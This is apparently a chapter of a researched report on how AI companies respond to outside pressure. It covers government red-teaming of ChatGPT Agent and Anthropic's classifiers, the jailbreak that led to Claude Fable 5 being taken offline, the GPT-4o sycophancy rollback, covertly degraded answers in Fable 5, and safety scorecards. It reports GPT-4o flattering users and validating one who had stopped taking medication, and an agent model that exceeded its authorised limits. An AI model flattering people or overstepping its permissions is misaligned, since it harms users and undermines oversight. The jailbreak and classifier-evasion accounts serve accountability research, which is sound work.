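UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also look for flaws, with more access than a bounty hunter gets. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two agencies had found.

In July, CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together, they could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

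UK AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing universal jailbreaks. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes, trained its classifiers further and enforced its policies more strictly.

The agencies tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. They found ways to make the classifiers misinterpret their input, which Anthropic blocked. They also developed a universal jailbreak that hid a harmful conversation from the company's usual detection methods. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

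These accounts come from the companies, which both benefit from looking cooperative and had good reason to credit two governments. But the companies name the critic, describe the flaw and state what happened next. One repair was made within one business day, so it was very likely a response to the criticism.

### The request for a safe harbour

Bounty hunters and government agencies test with a company's permission. Most independent researchers don't have permission, so they risk losing their accounts or, in principle, being sued.

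In March 2024 the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, along with an open letter that more than 350 people eventually signed. They argued that the risk of a ban or a lawsuit was discouraging research that the public needed, and they asked AI companies for two protections:

- *A legal safe harbour.* The company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosing flaws.
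- *A technical safe harbour.* The company protects such researchers from losing their accounts. It could let universities or another independent body vet them, and give anyone it suspends a fair appeal.

Criminals would also claim to be researchers, and a company can't tell a user's intentions from a prompt. The proposal deals with this problem reasonably well. Outside vetting would screen many applicants in advance, and the legal promise would cover only people who had reported what they found and caused no harm.

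OpenAI responded before the letter was public. According to Longpre and colleagues, it read an early draft and then extended the protection it already promised security researchers to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is good evidence of influence, because the change closely matches the request and came after OpenAI was approached privately. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities the new wording protected.

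Supporters of AI research had asked for an exemption from US rules against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to grant it on the Copyright Office's advice, partly because the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' own terms.

A year after the letter, Longpre and more than 30 others, some of whom had helped find the ChatGPT flaw in 2023, went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They observed that testers often don't know where to report a problem that isn't a conventional security flaw, and that a jailbreak for one company's model may well work on others. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of conduct for testers, and a shared centre to send each report to every affected company. They also asked developers to accept reports of every kind of flaw and to protect the people who send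 them.

As far as the companies' public terms show, this is how matters stood in late 2026:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over good-faith testing | Security research and some research on model safety | Mainly security research and its own bounties | Mainly security research | Mainly security research |
| Outside vetting, or an independent appeal against bans | None known | None known | None known | None known |
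| Reports accepted for every kind of flaw | Security flaws, and selected jailbreaks by invitation | Security flaws, and jailbreaks through bounties and a hacking-related programme | Security flaws in AI products, with jailbreaks left to ordinary user feedback | Mainly security flaws |
| Shared centre open to outsiders | No | No | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities with one another. This agreement covers part of the last request, but outside testers cannot use it to submit reports.

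On the whole this is partial adoption. The companies extended protections they already gave to security researchers, and mostly kept control of who may test their safeguards and for what. They gave least ground on account bans, which are probably a more common worry for a tester than a lawsuit. A ban takes the company seconds and needs no judge. (The policy that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after researchers complained of sabotage was a separate dispute.)

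### How a reported flaw took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days later both models were offline:

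- *By 11 June.* Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic, as Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports.
- *11 June.* Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled about something else. They urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.
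- *12 June, 1 p.m. in Washington.* The government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours.
- *5.21 p.m.* Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department.
- *About 10 p.m.* Users lost access.
- *26 June.* The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
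- *30 June.* It lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the times of the call and the loss of access, and reports that at least five other companies contacted officials about the model. It is unclear whether Amazon meant to trigger any of this. In Nolan's account, Jassy raised the matter almost by chance and stressed that other developers' models worried him too, but Axios describes Amazon calling officials to share its report.

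The order required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog classifies the order as an "is informed" requirement, in which the Commerce Department notifies one company by letter that it needs a licence. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, called the order a significant new use of a 2018 law on export controls. The department had not consulted other agencies through a formal review, and an official later told Congress that it didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026).

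### Whether the flaw was serious

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

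Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but independent specialists mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had been shown the report by Anthropic, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, thought the output was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports a similar view from the security expert Alex Stamos.

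The government objected partly to how Anthropic had handled the report. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Even if Anthropic was right about the flaw, Amazon had nowhere else to take its concern. No neutral body existed to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and the companies had no common scale for rating one.

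Politics may have mattered as well. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But hostility towards Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because later in June the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which officials considered as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI began with 20 approved partners, according to Quartz, and Sam Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

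### Repairing the flaw and repairing the process

Anthropic fixed the flaw in less than three weeks by training a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extremely strong.

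The company later loosened the restriction, allowing the next version, Fable 5.1, to look for weaknesses in software but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents this as an improvement for defenders, with about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session for programmers. The change fits Anthropic's argument that the original flaw was minor. It also suggests that the June repair was made more to satisfy the government than to remove a danger.

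The changes to procedure will probably matter more. Anthropic promised to:

- give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response;
- set up a team to watch for reports of important jailbreaks around the clock;
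- accept reports of hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. (The announcement mentions no payment.)

Some of these commitments extended existing work, since the company had already cooperated with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. But they were also a condition of getting its models back online. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a second shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

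Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft it published in July rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. On Anthropic's own account of the Amazon finding, the flaw that took Fable 5 offline would probably have scored 0. Other companies and governments have reason to examine the comparison with existing tools closely, because it lowers a jailbreak's score as competing models become more dangerous.

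The scale partly meets the 2025 request for standard reports, though only for hacking. It would help a company and an official argue from a common reference, but the draft does not specify who decides when they disagree.

A company changes its process when it alters how it looks for flaws, judges their severity or handles the people who report them. By that standard, the seven cases with a known repair compare as follows:

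| Flaw | Repair | Known change of process |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data (2023) | Blocked the requests | None |
| Part of commercial models (2024) | Restricted the services | None |
| Anthropic's public challenge (2025) | Updated the classifiers | Further bounties, already its practice |
| ChatGPT Agent's security (CAISI, 2025) | Fixed in one business day | None |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards (UK AISI, 2025) | Several fixes | None |
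| Anthropic's classifiers (both agencies, 2025) | Redesigned the safeguards | None, though the redesign covered a whole class of attacks |
| Fable 5 (Amazon, 2026) | New classifier | Wider government testing, a monitoring team and a reporting programme |

The companies fixed the flaw in all seven cases and clearly changed their process in one. They may have done so in others, since a company can improve its internal checks without announcing it. The technical finding in the one clear case was among the least alarming of the seven, but it reached a government that could take the product off the market.

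## Quick reversals by OpenAI and Anthropic after users objected

Developers have sometimes reversed decisions within days of users objecting, even when the users had no technical flaw to report. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT within four days of its full release. In June 2026, Anthropic dropped a hidden restriction on its newest model about a day after launch. But users don't always ask for something safer. In August 2025, they persuaded OpenAI to bring back a model that, by the company's own measurements, flattered people more than its replacement did.

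### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update that made it very sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

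The problem came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI rewards the model's answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The weight given to each measure affects how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

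OpenAI had some warning before the full release. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version early seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

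### The rollback and two explanations

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that many users posted screenshots of the flattery. In one widely shared exchange, the model praised someone who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. On Sunday 27 April, Sam Altman publicly admitted that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

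OpenAI says it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. It might therefore have acted without the public ridicule, though perhaps more slowly. Either way, it was responding to its users, and in its first explanation it thanked everyone who had spoken up. No new law or competitor's move explains the reversal better. OpenAI fully acted on the criticism of the behaviour itself.

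In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a much longer account, admitting that it had released the update despite its testers' doubts. Willison was delighted and compared it to a good engineering report on an outage. The criticism may have encouraged OpenAI to say more, but the second post came only days after the first, so the company had probably already begun investigating.

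### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI made several promises in the two posts. Its later launches and system cards show that it kept some of them:

| Promise | What OpenAI did later |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a release | Published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Let users choose between default personalities | Offered four preset personalities with GPT-5 |
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch | No known case involving flattery |
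| Add a trial phase for volunteers before some releases | No clear public example |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders can't tell |
| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Partly kept |

The best evidence concerns the first promise. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that it had scored answers for flattery and used the scores to train the model to be less sycophantic. On a test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. OpenAI's early figures from real conversations are more convincing, because a model can learn to do well on a measure that resembles its training without improving much elsewhere. In those conversations, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard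 safety tests for new models.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of an Astra model that did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is the closest case to a launch blocked over behaviour, but the fault was a different one, and OpenAI did not connect the decision to its 2025 promise.

OpenAI was less consistent about announcing changes. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was rerouting some emotional messages from GPT-4o to a newer, more cautious model. OpenAI had announced a plan of this kind at the start of the month, but ChatGPT gave no notice when it switched models, so users had to ask which one was answering.

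### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many people complained that the new model was colder. Some had relied on GPT-4o for their work, and others described it as a friend or a partner and said they were grieving. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only because users objected, and it was still available that September.

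Altman promised the next day that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and within a week OpenAI had restored it to the model menu for all of them. He wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people depended on. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer and said that this did not increase sycophancy in its internal tests.

The GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 for sycophancy, though it was not the version withdrawn in April. GPT-5 was better on the point that users had complained about in April, but a different group of users demanded GPT-4o back. Their demand wasn't unreasonable, since losing a companion overnight can hurt someone who has come to depend on it, and OpenAI could have given notice. But the people most attached to a flattering model may also be those it is most likely to harm. That October, OpenAI estimated that about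 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, which would be more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The same conflict had appeared in April on a smaller scale. Users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and their approval in the early trial had persuaded OpenAI to release that version. Flattering answers can leave people worse off over time even if they enjoy each one.

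OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then, several families were suing the company over deaths and mental breakdowns that they blamed on GPT-4o.

### What Anthropic hid in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's reversal concerned a policy it introduced with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company restricted the model in four areas. Three were hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request in one of these three areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

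The fourth area was the development of frontier language models, which includes building the systems that train them and designing AI chips. Here Anthropic intended to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It lists three possible methods:

- *Prompt modification.* Anthropic changes the user's request before the model processes it.
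- *Steering vectors.* Anthropic adjusts the numbers inside the model as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.* Anthropic gives the model a small amount of extra training that alters how it answers.

Some news reports described a silent switch to a less capable model, which Anthropic had expressly ruled out. Anthropic also had not said that the model would insert errors, so the word "sabotaged" in Dent's headline goes somewhat beyond what the company disclosed. The effect on a researcher could still be similar, because someone who got a poor answer could not tell whether the problem was too hard or Anthropic had made the model worse at it. In an early prototype, the interventions caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic estimated that the version it launched would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in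 fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic described the three visible restrictions and promised customers that they would know whenever one applied. It did not mention the fourth there, but disclosed it in a paragraph of the public 319-page system card, where hardly any customer would have found it unaided.

### Anthropic's reasons

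Anthropic kept its explanation of the restriction when it revised the card. The company says in its *System Card* (2026) that it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical barrier would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

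After the backlash, Anthropic added a national security argument, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the restriction until it apologised, in a statement that Willison reproduced. Its reason was that people can use refusals to find the boundary of a visible safeguard, then reword a request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be sturdier and broader, which takes longer to build and blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly with few false alarms, and a hidden restriction could be narrow enough to allow both.

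### Two complaints and one concession

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours of the launch. They came from open-source researchers already critical of Anthropic and from AI safety experts who usually side with it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities in a few companies slows scientific progress. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* adds that customers, partners and investors also objected.

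Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier that downgrades requests about AI research, as it did in the other areas. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the restriction but thought hiding it was unacceptable, because if only 0.03 per cent of requests are affected but far more people suspect that theirs are, the suspicion does more damage than a visible restriction triggered ten times as often.

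Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the danger is that AI speeds up its own development, the leading company should stop using its top model for that work and let everyone else use it, because then the frontier would not advance. Anthropic would presumably reply that it is more careful than the developers it wants to hold back, but outsiders have to take its word for that. As thezvi noticed, Anthropic's position also contains some tension. The company had concluded that the model was not close to replacing its own researchers, yet considered it capable enough to keep from its rivals' researchers.

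On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would now send flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 and show a notice, as in the other three areas. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal that stated the reason. The next day Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

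This was almost exactly what Lambert had suggested. Anthropic named no critic, and it could have arrived at the remedy on its own because it already used it elsewhere. But it reversed its policy a day after announcing it, during an outcry, and apologised for what had angered people. The outcry is by far the most likely explanation for the reversal.

Two days after the apology, a government order took Fable 5 offline until July, but the limits on AI development were still in place that autumn, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. By then they covered a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and writing low-level software for certain unusual chips. Anthropic charges for requests it refuses in this area even if the model has not begun to answer. The company says this makes coordinated attacks on its safeguards harder, and that its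 classifiers make fewer mistakes here than they do for hacking. It later applied a similar restriction, also with a notice to users, to another model, Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

This is a case of partial adoption because Anthropic fully met the complaint about secrecy but rejected the complaint about the restriction. It also warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false alarms until it improved the classifiers. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but thought it had not restored trust.

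Anthropic also kept its rule of storing all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks. Some independent testers withheld their confidential test questions because of the rule, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, and others found that the visible safeguards sent parts of their tests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had relaxed the storage rule for eligible customers by the time it released Fable 5.2 in November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. It has not said whether the testers' difficulties contributed to the change.

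### Why these reversals took days

Google and xAI took weeks to publish their missing safety reports, and OpenAI has still not published the test scores at which it would call a model dangerous. The reversals were faster mainly because they were easy to carry out. OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic already had a visible safeguard working in three other areas. Neither company needed anyone's permission or had to delay a product. OpenAI was slower when it had to build something new, publishing its first sycophancy results three months after promising to test for the problem.

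The people complaining were customers, and many could switch to a competitor the same day. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it did so only for paying users. Anthropic's planned share sale gave it another reason to avoid a long dispute with software developers. Both companies reversed course before cancelled subscriptions could have reduced their revenue much. This fits research on boycotts, which found that damage to a company's reputation mattered more than lost sales.

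It also helped that critics could see either the behaviour or the policy they objected to. Anyone using ChatGPT could see it flatter them, but users couldn't have seen Fable 5 holding back, so Anthropic's critics depended entirely on a paragraph about the policy that the company had chosen to publish. A developer that did the same thing without disclosing it would probably have faced no backlash, which gives companies a reason to disclose less. thezvi observes that every AI company already shapes its models' answers in ways that users can't see.

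Even so, a company can refuse a demand that would be easy to meet. OpenAI kept routing emotional messages to a more cautious model after users objected in September 2025, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite a second round of protests. Both decisions were visible and easy to reverse, and both upset paying customers. But they reduced the risk of harm to vulnerable users, and OpenAI was facing lawsuits over such harm.

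## Public scorecards and the weakening of safety frameworks

Public scorecards cover dozens of a company's practices, whereas users who object to a new model usually object to one decision. Scorecards are also updated every six or twelve months, so a company that ignores a poor result can expect the same complaint again. The two that track frontier developers are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what companies disclose, and the AI Safety Index, which grades how responsibly they behave. Companies have disclosed some new information because of these scorecards, but between 2025 and 2026, four of the companies with the best safety grades weakened their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

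### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The researchers hoped that showing companies how they compared with competitors would motivate them to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

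The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. A company can earn a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, for naming the outsiders who tested a model before release, or for publishing its policy on legal action against good-faith testers.

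*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its provisional scores, and many went on to email and meet with the researchers. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage, nearly a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it makes to answer the researchers.

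| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

These numbers rose sharply and then fell sharply, but the method changed both times. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but it asked companies to submit reports, whereas in 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves. Through these reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The new disclosures were real, but some companies might have made them a year earlier if asked.

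The 2025 scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. The researchers also made the scoring stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic was among the companies that stopped submitting reports.

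A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. IBM got 95 points in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, largely because it disclosed how it had built its model, which was far less capable than those of the frontier developers.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letters calling for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, has published the AI Safety Index since December 2024. The index's stated aim is to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards (*AI Safety Index*, 2026, summary).

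The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- *Risk assessment*: tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and bounties.
- *Current harms*: results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- *Safety frameworks*: how a company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks.
- *Existential safety*: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
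- *Governance and accountability*: company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Information sharing*: technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation.

Staff at the institute collect public evidence and send each company a survey of 35 questions. A panel of seven outside experts then grades the companies from A to F in the domains they know best. The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the domain grades into an overall grade. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a company can't tell exactly why it lost points. Stanford's researchers, by contrast, explain each point they award or withhold.

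Two of the indicators measure a company's relations with the institute itself: whether the company answered the survey and whether it endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could have sound safety practices and still disagree with that call.

Six companies have appeared in every edition:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
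| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Average score of the six (maximum 4.3) | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary, and the institute's report still lists it as a C+ in one place. The number of indicators also grew from 33 in July 2025 to 37 a year later, and three of the seven reviewers in 2026 were not on the July 2025 panel. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

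### What ratings did in other industries

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied how several hundred companies responded to environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised investors on socially responsible companies. KLD had greatly expanded the number of companies it rated, for reasons unrelated to how any one of them behaved, so Chatterji and Toffel could compare companies that had just received their first poor ratings with others. Simply comparing companies before and after a poor rating would have been misleading, because a company with an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year anyway.

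The poorly rated companies later improved their environmental performance more than the rest. The effect was strongest among companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving, such as those in heavily regulated industries. The title of an earlier version of the study, Chatterji and Toffel's *Shamed and Able*, summed up the finding.

A good rating may have the opposite effect. In a later study of 379 companies in the 1990s, charitable giving fell by about 25 per cent immediately after KLD rated a company's philanthropy highly, according to BYU Marriott (2022). The researchers attributed this to philanthropy being more controversial among businesses then, so that some companies did not welcome the praise. That explanation applies less well to AI safety, because few companies would be embarrassed by praise for it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More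 Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) adds that there is surprisingly little research on whether such ratings work at all.

Bad ratings also seem more informative than good ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's lists of environmental concerns summarised past performance fairly well and gave some indication of later pollution, but that its lists of environmental strengths did not accurately predict pollution.

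If AI companies behave in the same way, those with the worst grades should improve the most, and should start with whatever is cheapest.

### What AI companies did after poor ratings

The Transparency Index seems to fit this prediction. Amazon, which came last in 2023, rose from 12 points to 39 by 2025, and AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. But the new criteria and the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average could explain some of this. Chatterji and Toffel could compare rated companies with unrated ones, which is hard to do here because the AI scorecards have graded nearly all the leading developers from the start.

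The larger companies seem mainly to want to avoid embarrassment. In 2025, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 31 and 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

Meta's grade in the AI Safety Index rose from an F to a D+, as the theory predicts. Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, but the Seoul commitments required one by then anyway. xAI's grade started low and fell further, and the company did not answer the institute's survey in 2026.

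The July 2025 edition offers a more direct test, because the institute listed changes that it thought each company could make "with relatively modest effort". If cheap requests succeed, these should have. The following table compares some of the requests in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with what the institute reported a year later:

| Request in July 2025 | Kind of change | Position in July 2026 |
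|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI) | Disclosure | Only Anthropic had done so |
| Publish safety tests in model cards (xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek) | Disclosure | Meta had improved, xAI's tests had "gaping holes", and the others offered little or nothing |
| Publish the safety framework promised in Seoul (Zhipu AI) | Disclosure | Not published |
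| Fix an extreme weakness to jailbreaks before the next release (DeepSeek) | Safeguard | No fix reported, and poor results on safety benchmarks |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling human-level or superhuman AI (all companies) | Planning | No company had an explicit strategy, according to the reviewers |

This is a poor record, and the institute can't take credit for all the successes. A separate campaign or SB 53 could explain Anthropic's whistleblowing policy equally well. xAI published its final framework and the Grok 4 model card 34 days after the institute's request, but rival researchers had also been complaining.

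The best evidence that a scorecard caused a change comes from Stanford's 2025 Transparency Index. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made safety promises to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protection, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies are different, so the numbers don't show exactly how many changed. Companies that did respond may only have described security measures they already had.

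Disclosure can improve safeguards if outsiders find a weakness and press the company to fix it, but there is little sign that the scorecards have achieved this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that almost no company had secured a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

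Trials with human participants on biological risk may have become less common. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, so they answer Righetti's objection that a model's own test score is a poor guide to its effect on a person. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only such trials. A year later, it reported that no company had run one on the flagship model the institute assessed.

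The institute concedes that it can't always distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that doesn't describe its safeguards. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Writing more is therefore an easier way for a company to raise its grade than quietly improving its security.

### OpenAI's exception for less careful competitors

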